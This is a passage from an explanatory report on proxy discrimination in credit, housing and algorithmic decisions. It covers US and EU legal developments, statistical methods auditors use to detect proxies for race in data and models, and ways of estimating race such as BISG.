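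Opponents have filed two lawsuits against the rule, and both appear to be pending. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 but did not ask for a temporary block, so the rule took effect. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

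The central legal question is whether Congress meant the credit act to cover unintended effects. The 2015 housing judgment rested partly on the wording of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making a home unavailable because of race and so refers to consequences. The credit act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, and the CFPB says this wording does not reach unintended effects. NCLC is an advocacy group whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs in Massachusetts. Its article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* counters that congressional reports from the 1970s expressly adopted the effects test from *Griggs*. Congress also amended the act many times without objecting to that test.

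The CFPB's argument about the wording is stronger than its opponents', but its argument about the history is weaker. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point, and these suits may not settle it. The first suit also challenges the procedure, including a comment period of only 32 days that still drew over 60,000 comments, and a judge could strike down the rule on procedural grounds alone.

### State law

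Federal changes do not repeal state laws. On 17 September 2026, fourteen attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts, New York and California, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They restated that unjustified disparate impact remains illegal and argued that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. The document creates no new duties, so it serves mainly as a warning that these states will keep bringing cases.

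The states' own laws matter more. Maryland added a ban on policies with a discriminatory effect to its fair housing law in May 2026, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that disparate impact may break state law, as NCLC reports. Massachusetts relied partly on federal credit law in its settlement with the student lender Earnest. In a similar case today, it would have to rely on its own law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the federal law.

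### Choosing postcodes to help a group

The CFPB's wording forbids proxies chosen to favor a group as well as those chosen to harm one. This reflects an argument that conservative lawyers have made since 2023, when the Supreme Court ended racial preferences in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. They say that if a college may not prefer applicants because they are Black, it may not prefer applicants from certain ZIP codes in order to admit more Black students.

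Alison Somin and Erin Wilcox of the Pacific Legal Foundation, whom Culver quotes, want courts to apply strict scrutiny to such choices. A government would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that its rule goes no further than necessary. Somin and Wilcox rely on Chief Justice Roberts's statement in the 2023 judgment that the Constitution also forbids doing indirectly what it forbids doing directly.

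The Justice Department took a similar position in July 2025, in guidance warning organisations that receive federal money against intentionally using neutral criteria as substitutes for race or sex. One example was recruiting in particular areas or institutions mainly because of their racial make-up, without another legitimate reason to choose them. The guidance does not bind courts, but a university or city that ignores it risks an investigation and the loss of funds.

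Courts have so far been less receptive. For one year, Boston's three selective public schools gave 20% of their places to the students with the best grades in the city and divided the rest among ZIP codes. Parents sued, arguing that the plan aimed to reduce the number of white and Asian students. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2023, partly because those students' share of places was still larger than their share of the city's school-age population. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024.

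The argument is internally consistent. If discrimination means choosing a variable because of race, it shouldn't matter which race benefits. The difficulty is that an organisation often learns about racial gaps for a different reason, to find out whether its rules are fair. HUD objects even to that, arguing in its August proposal that the risk of liability pushes organisations to count people by race and then balance the results, which the Constitution forbids.

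That describes some responses to a disparity but not others. The lender in the town would count applicants by race to find the disparity, but the savings rule it adopted would treat every applicant alike and predict default better. The search for a less discriminatory model is a harder case. If two models are equally accurate and the lender picks the one with the smaller racial gap, race is the reason for the choice, and an opponent could say the lender designed the model to advantage group B.

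The nearest precedent is a 2009 Supreme Court case about jobs. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than Black ones. The Court ruled that this was discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that using the results would make it liable. But it added that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to give every group a fair chance. By analogy, a lender takes less legal risk by comparing models before launch than by changing decisions afterwards. No Supreme Court ruling extends this to credit models, so lenders may now face federal legal risk if they look for alternative models, and they face legal risk in some states if they don't.

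### Electricity meters in Dupnitsa

European Union law also distinguishes intended from unintended effects, but it separates them differently. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin, while indirect discrimination means putting an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage through an apparently neutral rule. A company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it used appropriate and necessary means to reach a legitimate aim, but it can almost never justify direct discrimination.

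In a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity company CHEZ hung the meters on poles six to seven metres above the ground, compared with about 1.7 metres in other districts. CHEZ said it needed the height to stop tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and did not identify as Roma, complained that she could not read her meter and suspected that her bills were too high.

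The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-83/14 (2015) that Nikolova could still rely on the Directive, because she suffered the treatment alongside the people it was aimed at. In the two-district town, the 200 members of group A who live in South would have the same protection. The Court listed signs of direct discrimination for the Bulgarian judge to weigh. CHEZ used the high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and it had claimed in other proceedings that Roma people did most of the tampering. It also imposed the practice on everyone in the district for years, whether or not anyone had tampered with their meter.

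The Court left it to the Bulgarian judge to decide why CHEZ had acted. If ethnic origin was not the reason, the practice would still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ could justify it. The judge would have to ask whether the company could have stopped the tampering with less restrictive measures, and whether the insult to honest customers outweighed the benefit. An American court applying the CFPB's standard would mostly stop after deciding why the company had acted.

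### Denmark's "transformation areas"

Ten years later the Court considered a rule that openly used an aggregate feature. Under Danish law, public housing areas are assessed on employment, crime, education and income. An area that does badly on two of these is "vulnerable". A vulnerable area where more than 50% of residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" is a "parallel society", and after five years as one it becomes a "transformation area". The local authorities must then cut the share of family public housing there to 40% by 2030, by selling, converting or demolishing homes.

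Under these criteria, two areas can have the same unemployment and crime, but only the one with more "non-Western" residents has to end leases. That category covers everyone from outside the EU except people from a short list of countries that includes Norway, the United States and Australia. Some of the people in it are Danish citizens. Tenants in Ringparken (Slagelse) and Mjølnerparken (Copenhagen) sued. Their own origin had no bearing on whether they lost their homes, because the law applied the criteria to the neighbourhood as a whole.

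According to its press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court ruled on 18 December 2025 in case C-417/23 that country of birth or nationality alone cannot establish someone's ethnic origin, which also depends on factors such as language, religion and culture. A category can still be inseparably linked to ethnic origin even if it covers many ethnic groups. A higher risk of losing one's home can count as less favourable treatment, as can stigmatising language in the law or its preparatory documents.

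The Court left the Danish judge to decide whether Denmark had discriminated. If the 50% criterion is really based on the ethnic origin of most residents, the discrimination is direct. If not, the judge must examine whether the law puts some ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether it pursues social cohesion consistently, given that it spares equally poor areas with fewer immigrants. The judge must also consider the right to respect for the home.

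The Court's adviser, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, had gone further and called the law direct discrimination. Greco, in *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU*, regards the judgment as a missed opportunity to confront structural discrimination. The judgment still helps anyone challenging a decision about a place, because the tenants did not have to show that an official had looked at their ethnicity. Once they establish a presumption of discrimination, the Danish ministry has to prove that it relied only on objective factors.

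### Why data protection law stops at the person

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, names anti-discrimination law and data protection law as the most relevant tools against discriminatory AI. For purely aggregate data, usually only anti-discrimination law is available.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only data about identifiable people. South's crime rate of 60 relates to 1,000 people and identifies none of them. If a bank uses a table of such rates to decide which branch to close, residents therefore can't demand a copy, object to the processing or invoke the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions. The GDPR does cover the police files from which someone calculated the rate, but not the rate itself if it no longer identifies anyone. Rates for very small areas,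 such as the smallest tract in the Boston data, can be an exception.

Once a lender copies the rate into an applicant's file, the applicant gains rights over it, including the right to ask for a correction. But a correction may not help, because the rate may be accurate for South and the applicant's complaint is that the lender should not judge them by it.

The GDPR also gives extra protection to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a case about publishing the names of officials' partners, that this protection extends to information from which others can deduce a sensitive fact. It is unclear whether a person's district "reveals" their ethnic origin if guesses based on it are right 80% of the time. If it does, almost every address in a segregated city would be sensitive data, and ordinary deliveries would need a special legal basis. Otherwise, lenders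 can use a strong proxy without triggering the extra protection.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap, because its rules on data apply whether or not the data are personal. They cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance or select job applicants. Under Article 10, developers of such systems must manage the data they use for training and testing. Several of the duties bear directly on aggregate features:

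- documenting where the data came from and how the developer prepared them;
- stating what the data are supposed to measure, which for a crime rate means admitting that it counts recorded offences;
- examining the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's output affects its future input, as in the patrol loop;
- taking suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
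- taking account of the place where people will use the system, so that a model trained in one country or city fits another.

Article 10 also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when they cannot find and correct bias any other way. This removes one obstacle to correcting for proxy effects, which requires knowing which group at least some people belong to.

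The Act does not limit how well an input may predict ethnicity, nor does it require developers to remove proxies. Its list of high-risk uses does not include car insurance or a bank's choice of which branch to close, so only anti-discrimination law, and not the GDPR or Article 10, applies to the bank's table of crime rates.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring and the other listed uses. Which date applies to a lender depends on whether that amendment has become law.

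## How can an auditor find proxies in a dataset or a model?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data but doesn't specify which tests to run. American lenders have checked their models for decades, but regulators have never given them an official test, measure or cut-off. According to the interviews in *The Fair Lending Model*, lenders' staff usually start by reading the list of inputs and asking whether each has a sensible link to creditworthiness. They then check whether any input correlates strongly with a protected attribute. Lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists.

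Reading the list doesn't help with embeddings, or with harmless-looking columns that reveal race only in combination. For those, an auditor needs calculations.

| Method | Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity test | Can the data predict the group? | The data and the group of a sample of people, but no model |
| Proxy-use search | Does a part of the model rely on that information? | The same, plus the model's code or weights |
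| Removal, permutation and Shapley values | How much does each input matter? | A model to run or retrain, but nobody's group |
| Minimal explanation | Could only one group meet the reasons for a decision? | The model's full logic and facts about the population |
| Spatial scan | Do outcomes differ across the map? | Decisions and locations only |

Even a lender's own developers may lack this access. Many lenders let only a separate fair-lending team see borrowers' race or estimates of it. One lender gives its developers a tool that automatically reports a model's disparities, but limits how often they can run it. The lender's lawyer worried that someone who tried 150 versions of a model could infer the demographic data.

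### Predicting the group from the data

In a capacity test, the auditor trains a classifier, a model that sorts people into categories, to predict each person's group from the features. The auditor then checks the predictions on people who were not in the training data.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the classifier gives a random member of group B a higher score than a random member of group A, counting ties as half. In the two-district town, 64% of such pairs have the member of B in South and the member of A in North. In another 32%, both live in the same district, so their scores tie. The crime rate's AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the classifier always scores the member of B higher.

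The balanced error rate, the average of the two groups' error rates, is 20% here. It is safer than plain accuracy when one group is small. If group B made up 3% of the town, a classifier that put everyone in group A would be 97% accurate but have a balanced error rate of 50%.

Mutual information is the amount by which a feature reduces uncertainty about the group, measured in bits:

mutual information = *H*(group) − *H*(group | crime rate) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

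Suppose the file also contains the average exam result at each person's school and the default rate of their college. Each of the three features alone predicts a person's group correctly 80% of the time. Within each group the features are independent, so two members of group B from different districts are equally likely to have gone to any given school. The best guess is then the group that at least two of the features predict. All three are right for 0.8³ = 51.2% of people and exactly two for 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the guess is right for 89.6%.

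| Measure | Crime rate alone | All three features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 89.6% |
| Balanced error rate | 20% | 10.4% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Mutual information | 0.28 bits | 0.59 bits |

An auditor who tested the columns one by one would report 80% three times and miss the combined effect. Some features predict a person's group only in combination. Suppose half of each group works nights and half shops at the market, but the market shoppers are the night workers in group A and the day workers in group B. Neither fact alone helps predict a person's group, but the two together always reveal it. A classifier that only adds up weighted inputs would miss this, so the auditor should also try one that can detect interactions between inputs, such as a decision tree.

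The test also raises false alarms about models that never use the information, because it examines only the data. And the auditor must know which group at least some people belong to. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that if the auditor estimates race instead, the errors can hide real disparities or create false ones.

### Rare values and small pockets

The measures in the table average over everyone, so they can miss a value that gives away a few people completely. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes judging a feature by its most revealing value instead. For each value, or each tenth of the records in the case of a number, the auditor calculates the share of people who belong to the group, and then takes the highest share. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches

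threshold = *F* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s* + *F* × *s*)

Here *s* is the group's share of the whole dataset, and *F*, the Bayes factor, is how much a value must multiply the odds of belonging to the group. A single cut-off of 95% would be harder to reach for smaller groups. A value would have to multiply the odds by 614 for a group that makes up 3% of the data, by 19 for one that makes up half, and by only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%.

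Living in South changes the odds of belonging to group B from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4. The crime rate therefore passes when *F* is 19 (a 95% threshold) but fails when *F* is 3 (a 75% threshold). Sharma uses both settings in different experiments and suggests that companies choose *F* based on variables they already accept, such as credit scores. That is practical, but it makes current practice the standard for new variables.

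In one simulation, a fifth of people belonged to the group, but the share reached 91% in one narrow band of a feature that covered a tenth of the records. The AUC was still only 0.52 and the correlation 0.02. This comparison understates the AUC, because Sharma used the feature's raw value as the score. A classifier trained on the feature would have reached about 0.74. The case of a rare value is more convincing. When only 1% of people had a value that nearly always indicated group membership, the AUC was 0.51 even with a trained classifier.

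Sharma also tested the Adult dataset, which contains census records of about 48,000 people and is often used in research. Of the 295 people born in the Philippines, 95% were Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information still ranks birth in the United States as a better predictor of membership in that group, because being born there makes membership less likely for nearly 44,000 people.

Taking the highest of many shares inflates the result in small samples, since three people with the same rare value can easily belong to one group by chance. Sharma therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of each share and, in the Adult data, leaves out values with fewer than 30 records. As a result, the test can miss very small census tracts. The method also checks one column at a time, so it misses proxies formed by several columns together. It fails for ZIP codes if the auditor has estimated race from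 addresses, as American lenders often do. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

### Searching the steps of a model

Once the auditor knows that the data can reveal the group, the next task is to find out whether the model relies on that information. Datta and colleagues, whose definition of proxy use covers any step that both predicts the group and influences the result, also wrote an algorithm to find such steps:

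1. Write the model as a program made of arithmetic and if-then rules.
2. Cut out one expression, such as "crime rate above 40", and put a blank variable in its place.
3. Calculate the expression's association with the group and its influence on the decision, using the two measures in their definition.
4. Report the expression if both figures reach the chosen minimums, then repeat for every other expression.

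Suppose a lender in the two-district town refuses applicants from South who have no savings. As before, 40% of group B and 10% of group A have no savings in each district.

| Expression | Association with group | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the district's crime rate above 40? | 0.16 | 12.5% |
| Does the applicant have no savings? | 0.05 | 21% |
| The final decision | 0.09 | 28% |

Replacing a resident's answer about the district with another random resident's can change the decision only for the quarter of residents without savings. The two residents live in different districts half the time, so the swap changes 12.5% of decisions. With minimums of 0.1 and 10%, the auditor would report the district check. A test of the final decisions alone would miss the check because its result would fall just short of the minimum.

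An auditor can estimate influence to within 5 percentage points 95% of the time from about 740 random pairs of customers. Comparing every pair would take too long, since 100,000 customers make 10 billion pairs.

Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the Adult data, leaving out sex, to predict who earned over $50,000, as a bank might do to approve loans. The tree's first check used relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". This check strongly influenced the predictions and was closely linked to sex. They then repaired the tree automatically by replacing an expression with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduced accuracy the least. The repair kept the relationship check but replaced a later check on education, which lowered the relationship check's influence to an acceptable level.

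They also analysed the promotion rule in the New Haven firefighters' case. The rule as a whole had an association of only 0.044 with race, but its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Everyone who qualified for lieutenant was white. An auditor who ignored associations below 0.1 would have missed the problem that led to a Supreme Court case, so comparing the parts of a rule with one another can be more informative than applying a fixed cut-off.

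The search depends on how the program is written. Datta and colleagues examine the program's text because they proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. A company could therefore hide a proxy by rewriting the same calculation to break it up. The search also misses proxies made up of many weak expressions, and writing out a large neural network this way would produce far too many expressions to check. The search's false alarms are mostly steps that a company can justify. In a Japanese credit dataset, for instance, a check on joblessness was more closely linked to sex than the final decision was, but a lender has good reason to ask about work.

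### Proxies spread across a regression

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, dealt with scattered proxies in one common type of model. A linear regression predicts by adding up inputs *X*, each multiplied by a weight *β*. They call any part of that sum a component, even if it includes only a fraction of some terms:

*P* = *α*₁*β*₁*X*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*β*ₙ*X*ₙ, with every *α* between 0 and 1

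association = correlation(*P*, group)²

influence = variance(*P*) ÷ variance(prediction)

The model contains a proxy if any component reaches the minimum for both. In the two-district town, the district's correlation with the group is 0.6, so its association is 0.36. A component that adds the three independent features with equal weights has an association of 0.63.

A model has infinitely many components, so an auditor can't check them one by one. Yeom and colleagues treat each term as an arrow. Its length shows how much the term varies, and a smaller angle between it and the arrow for the group means a closer correlation. They then search for the longest arrow inside a cone around the group's arrow. This exact search sometimes stops before it finishes, so they also offer a fast approximation that overstates influence. If the approximation finds nothing, the model has no proxy above the minimums.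 If it finds a possible proxy, the auditor has to check whether it is real.

Yeom and colleagues tried this on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they fitted a regression that explained about 80% of the variation in 290,085 people's scores. The proxies for race were weak. Components with an association of at least 0.02 had an influence of up to 0.23, but the maximum influence fell to 0.04 when the association had to be at least 0.04, and to zero at 0.07. Gang membership accounted for much of what they found. When they exempted it because the police might justify using it, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033. These results are fairly good evidence that the formula did not rely much on race among people on the list. They don't show whether the police treated people fairly when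 they made the arrests that the model counts.

The second dataset covered violent crime in 1,994 American communities, with 90 mostly socioeconomic variables. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white shares of residents. The association with this difference was 0.48 for the recorded crime rate and 0.65 for the model's predictions, so the model strengthened the link. One component built from 58 variables had an association of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single variable. Exempting any one variable had little effect because others carried the same information.

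Another component varied 14.5 times as much as the final prediction, because other terms cancelled most of it out. An auditor should be careful with such a finding, since a component that the rest of the model cancels may hardly affect anyone. Yeom and colleagues advise against minimums much higher than 0.05, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. The method needs the model's weights and detects only straight-line relationships, so it would miss the night workers at the market.

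### Why importance scores mislead

Often an auditor can run a model but not read its code. Three common tests then show how much the output depends on each input:

- Removal: delete a column, retrain the model and see how much its accuracy falls.
- Permutation: shuffle one column among the customers, without retraining, and see how much the error rises.
- Shapley values, from game theory: add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one changes a person's prediction.

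All three give misleading results when one input can replace another. Suppose the town's insurer has two columns about each district, the crime rate and the average rent. Each column only separates North from South, so the insurer charges 108 and 152 whichever it uses. The typical error before any test is 16.

| Test of the crime rate | Model uses only the crime rate | Model splits the weight equally with rent |
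|---|---|---|
| Removal: typical error after retraining | 16 | 16 |
| Permutation: typical error after shuffling | 35.0 | 22.3 |
| Shapley value for a resident of South | 11 | 11 |

If an auditor removes the crime rate and retrains the model, the model uses rent instead, so the crime rate looks irrelevant. Permutation, which shuffles the crime rate among customers, gives different results for two models that charge identical prices. It also creates impossible customers, with South's crime rate and North's rent, who are unlike any in the training data.

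The Shapley value here averages the crime rate's effect over two orders, one where it is added before rent and one where it is added after. The average price is 130. Adding the crime rate first raises the price for a resident of South by 22, and adding it after rent changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 11. If the file had ten interchangeable columns about the district, each would get 2.2. An auditor who reviewed only inputs with values above 5 would find nothing, although the district moves every price by 22.

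This version of the Shapley value also gives rent 11 when the model doesn't use rent, which is a false alarm. Another version fills in each missing input from a random customer, regardless of the known inputs. It gives unused inputs zero, but like permutation, it depends on how training happened to split the weight among inputs.

The best remedy is to test all columns that depend on the address together. Removing both address columns from the insurer's file raises the typical error from 16 to 27.2, and this increase is the district's real contribution. Grouping is easy here because both columns are derived from the address. It is much harder when the substitutes are personal facts such as savings, surname or occupation, which overlap only partly.

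Most of the lenders' staff in *The Fair Lending Model* said they mainly reduced disparities by removing one input at a time. If a model has two columns for the district, staff can remove each in turn and wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the disparity, because the other column still identifies the district. Importance scores also can't show why an input matters, so an auditor has to combine them with a capacity test to learn whether an influential input also predicts the group.

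### Reasons that only one group can meet

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, look for a minimal explanation of a single decision. This is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, but would not if any fact were removed. A program removes one fact at a time and checks whether anyone who shares the remaining facts could get a different result. If so, it puts the fact back. For an applicant they call Hawa, this cuts ten facts to four: age, account balance, the length of the last loan and the purpose of the loan.

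The method then adds background knowledge, meaning rules that hold for every real person in the data. Another applicant, Yahya, got a good credit rating because of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his wish to buy a car and his being single. Sex was not one of these reasons, but the dataset contained no single woman who wanted a car loan, so only a man could have met all five.

Sonna and Grastien then ask whether a woman with equivalent merits would get the same result. They construct a matching explanation without the car or the single status. It leads to the same good rating, so they judge the decision fair even though its reasons are a proxy for sex. This conclusion depends on which explanations count as equivalent, which a person has to decide in advance.

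The method suits an individual complaint, but it identifies only perfect proxies. In the two-district town, it would never identify the district as a proxy, because 200 members of group A live in South and the same reasons could apply to them. It can also raise false alarms, since a combination missing from a small dataset may exist outside it. The method needs the model's complete logic, and Sonna and Grastien tested it only on a simplified German credit dataset in which every fact is a yes or a no.

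### Scanning the map

An auditor can use a spatial scan even if the model is secret and nobody recorded race. The scan searches the model's decisions for regions whose outcomes differ from those elsewhere. Comparing a fixed set of districts isn't enough, because the result depends on their borders. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) therefore test many possible regions and account for some looking unusual by chance.

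For each region, the auditor compares two explanations of the data. One has a single approval rate everywhere, and the other has one rate inside the region and another outside. Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 applicants in North and 50 of 100 in South, so 60% overall. The logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is

70 ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6) + 30 ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4) + 50 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 50 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 4.2

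The data are therefore about 67 times more likely if the districts have different rates than if they share one rate. To check whether this could be luck, the auditor keeps every applicant in place, repeatedly draws new decisions at random with a 60% chance of approval, and records the highest ratio on each map. If the real map ranks fifth among 1,000 maps, the p-value is 0.005. With only two districts, a ratio whose logarithm is about 3.9 gives that p-value. A scan of thousands of regions needs a higher ratio, because a high one is more likely to appear somewhere by luck.

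Sacharidis and colleagues scanned 206,418 mortgage decisions that Bank of America made in 2021, of which 62% were approvals. They divided the country into a grid of 100 by 50 cells and found 59 significant ones, where the logarithm of the likelihood ratio exceeded 9.6. The strongest result was in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications, so a significant region can be one that did unusually well. An older measure, based on how much approval rates vary between cells, picked out a place in Iowa with five applicants, all refused. With an overall refusal rate of 38%, five refusals in a row happen by chance about 0.8% of the time, which is not surprising on a map with thousands of cells.

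They also scanned a model that predicted whether crimes in Los Angeles were serious. The model recognised 58% of serious crimes across the city but only 51% of the almost 3,000 in one part of Hollywood. A scan can therefore find places where a model makes more mistakes, as well as places where it gives worse outcomes.

Its false alarms come mainly from legitimate differences. Incomes and debts vary by region, so a lender that treated everyone alike would still approve more people in some places. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) argues that the regulator has to state, before anyone examines the data, how much regional variation a fair system may show. If the regulator allows none, the auditor will count every regional difference as unfair, but if it allows any, the auditor can explain away the disparity between groups, because groups are themselves spread unevenly across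 regions.

A scan misses discrimination that is the same everywhere, and it is unlikely to find a disparity in a region with few applicants. An auditor also needs separate figures on who lives in a region to tell whether a disparity there follows ethnicity. A scan usually ties each person to one place, such as their home, although a card company may judge them by where they shop. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) extends the test to patterns of movement, so an auditor could compare people who live in North but spend their days in South with everyone else. This requires records of where people go, which reveal far more about them than a postcode does.

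## How can disparities be measured when nobody's race was recorded?

Most tests for proxies require knowing which group at least some people belong to, but this information is often missing from the records for legal reasons. When it is, an auditor can estimate each person's race, use totals for whole areas, or ask an organisation that already holds the information to link it to the decisions.

Suppose all 2,000 residents of the two-district town apply to one lender. It approves 900 of the 1,000 applicants in North (90%) and 600 of the 1,000 in South (60%). The lender knows each applicant's district but not their group. The auditor wants to know how much more often it approves members of group A than of group B.

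### Estimating race from surname and address

Health researchers developed BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, to study unequal medical care. Its formula is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) ÷ Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*′)

Here *r* is a group, *s* a surname and *g* an area. P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, usually taken from census tables. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's population that lives in the area. The sum covers every group, so the probabilities add up to 100%.

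Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B. South is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A, so for someone with this surname

- in South, the chance of belonging to B is (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or 63%;
- in North, it is (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or 10%.

If the auditor assigns each person to the more likely group, a brother who lives in South counts as a member of B and his sister who lives in North counts as a member of A.

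The formula is correct only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same group. Relatives often live near one another, so this is rarely exactly true. A newer version adds first names, which makes the labels more accurate but requires the same kind of assumption.

American regulators have relied on estimates of people's race in large cases, though Republican congressional staff called the method "junk science". In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over discriminatory pricing of car loans, and similar cases against other lenders followed until 2016.

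### When the label and the decision both depend on the address

BISG is partly circular when used to audit a model that uses location. The lender treats South worse, and the auditor is more likely to label someone B because they live in South. In the example, 37% of South residents with the surname belong to group A, but the auditor would count every refusal among these residents as a refusal of group B.

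Suppose surnames reveal nothing, so the label depends only on the district. The auditor could label everyone in South as B and everyone in North as A, or count each South resident as 80% B and 20% A and each North resident as 80% A and 20% B. The approval rates, 90% in North and 60% in South, fit at least two different lenders. One approves everyone in a district at the same rate, regardless of group. The other approves all of group A and half of group B in both districts.

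| Gap between A and B in approval rates | Lender that looks only at the district | Lender that looks only at the group |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 18 points | 50 points |
| Auditor gives everyone the likelier label | 30 points | 30 points |
| Auditor splits each person between the groups | 18 points | 18 points |

The labels exaggerate the gap at one lender and understate it at the other, and the auditor could not tell from a lender's file which error applied. Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out when each of these estimates is too high or too low. As *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* summarises their results, differences between areas, such as richer people living in mostly white ones, tend to push the estimates up. Differences within areas, such as a policy that favours minority applicants, can push them down. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off for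 assigning a label. An auditor who labelled only people with a probability of at least 80% would leave out the brother in South.

### What happens in a regression

Fair-lending auditors usually go further than comparing averages. They run a regression, which estimates how much a person's group affects a price or decision after accounting for factors such as age. Some insurance regulators now contemplate estimated race in such tests. If some of the labels are wrong, the estimate for each label is a mixture:

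estimate for label *j* = Σ (share of people labelled *j* who really belong to group *k*) × (true effect of group *k*)

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* used the records of 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes in North Carolina, where voters report their own race. The researchers assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex, for the same car and a driver with a clean record and good credit. They then compared the race voters reported with race labels based on first name, surname and address.

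Only 65% of Black voters were labelled Black, and 32% were labelled white. The labels look more accurate if you check only the people given each label, because 74% of those labelled Black were Black and 86% of those labelled white were white.

| Extra monthly premium compared with white voters | Voters' own answers | Expected from mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
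| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The middle column comes from the formula. About a fifth of the people labelled Black were white, so the average extra premium for that label is $2.08 instead of $2.66. For people labelled white it is $0.37, mainly because 11% of them were Black. The gap between the labels is therefore $1.71. If the errors had been otherwise unrelated to premiums, an audit would have missed about a third of the true gap.

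The actual estimate for Black voters was 29% too high because the method's errors varied with where people lived. Compared with its average error, the method labelled about 22 too many people Black for every 100 Black voters that a ZIP code had above the statewide share. It was more likely to label Black voters as white if they lived in mostly white areas, where premiums tended to be lower. After accounting for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimate was still $2.27, compared with a true figure of $1.74.

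This is close to a worst case for circularity, because a voter's premium in the data could vary only with ZIP code, age and sex. A real insurer also uses driving records and credit, so its prices would depend less on location. Among studies of real loans, two on mortgages found that estimated race exaggerated gaps, while one on loan approvals, which judged race from photographs, found that estimated race understated them.

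McCartan and colleagues (2025) try to correct the estimates by using surnames, assuming that a surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. That is reasonable when a formula that never receives the name makes the decision, but not when staff read the name on the application. Kallus and colleagues (2022) instead calculate the smallest and largest gap that the data allow. They treat the task as combining two datasets, one with decisions and addresses and one with addresses and race, and show that many different gaps fit both.

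### Working from area totals

Sociologists met the same difficulty long before BISG. In 1950 W. S. Robinson used the 1930 American census to compare correlations across states with correlations among individuals. Across the 48 states, the share of residents born abroad had a correlation of −0.53 with the share who were illiterate, which suggests that immigrants were more literate than other people. Among individuals the correlation was 0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The two results differed because immigrants tended to settle in states with higher literacy. Being Black was positively correlated with illiteracy in both calculations, but the correlation was 0.77 across states and only 0.20 among individuals. Social scientists now use the term "ecological fallacy" for drawing conclusions about individuals from patterns among areas.

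An auditor with only the lender's totals for North and South can still make an estimate, but each method adds an assumption.

If both groups in a district have the same chance of approval, the district's overall rate applies to each group. Group A's rate is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% and group B's is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%, a gap of 18 points.

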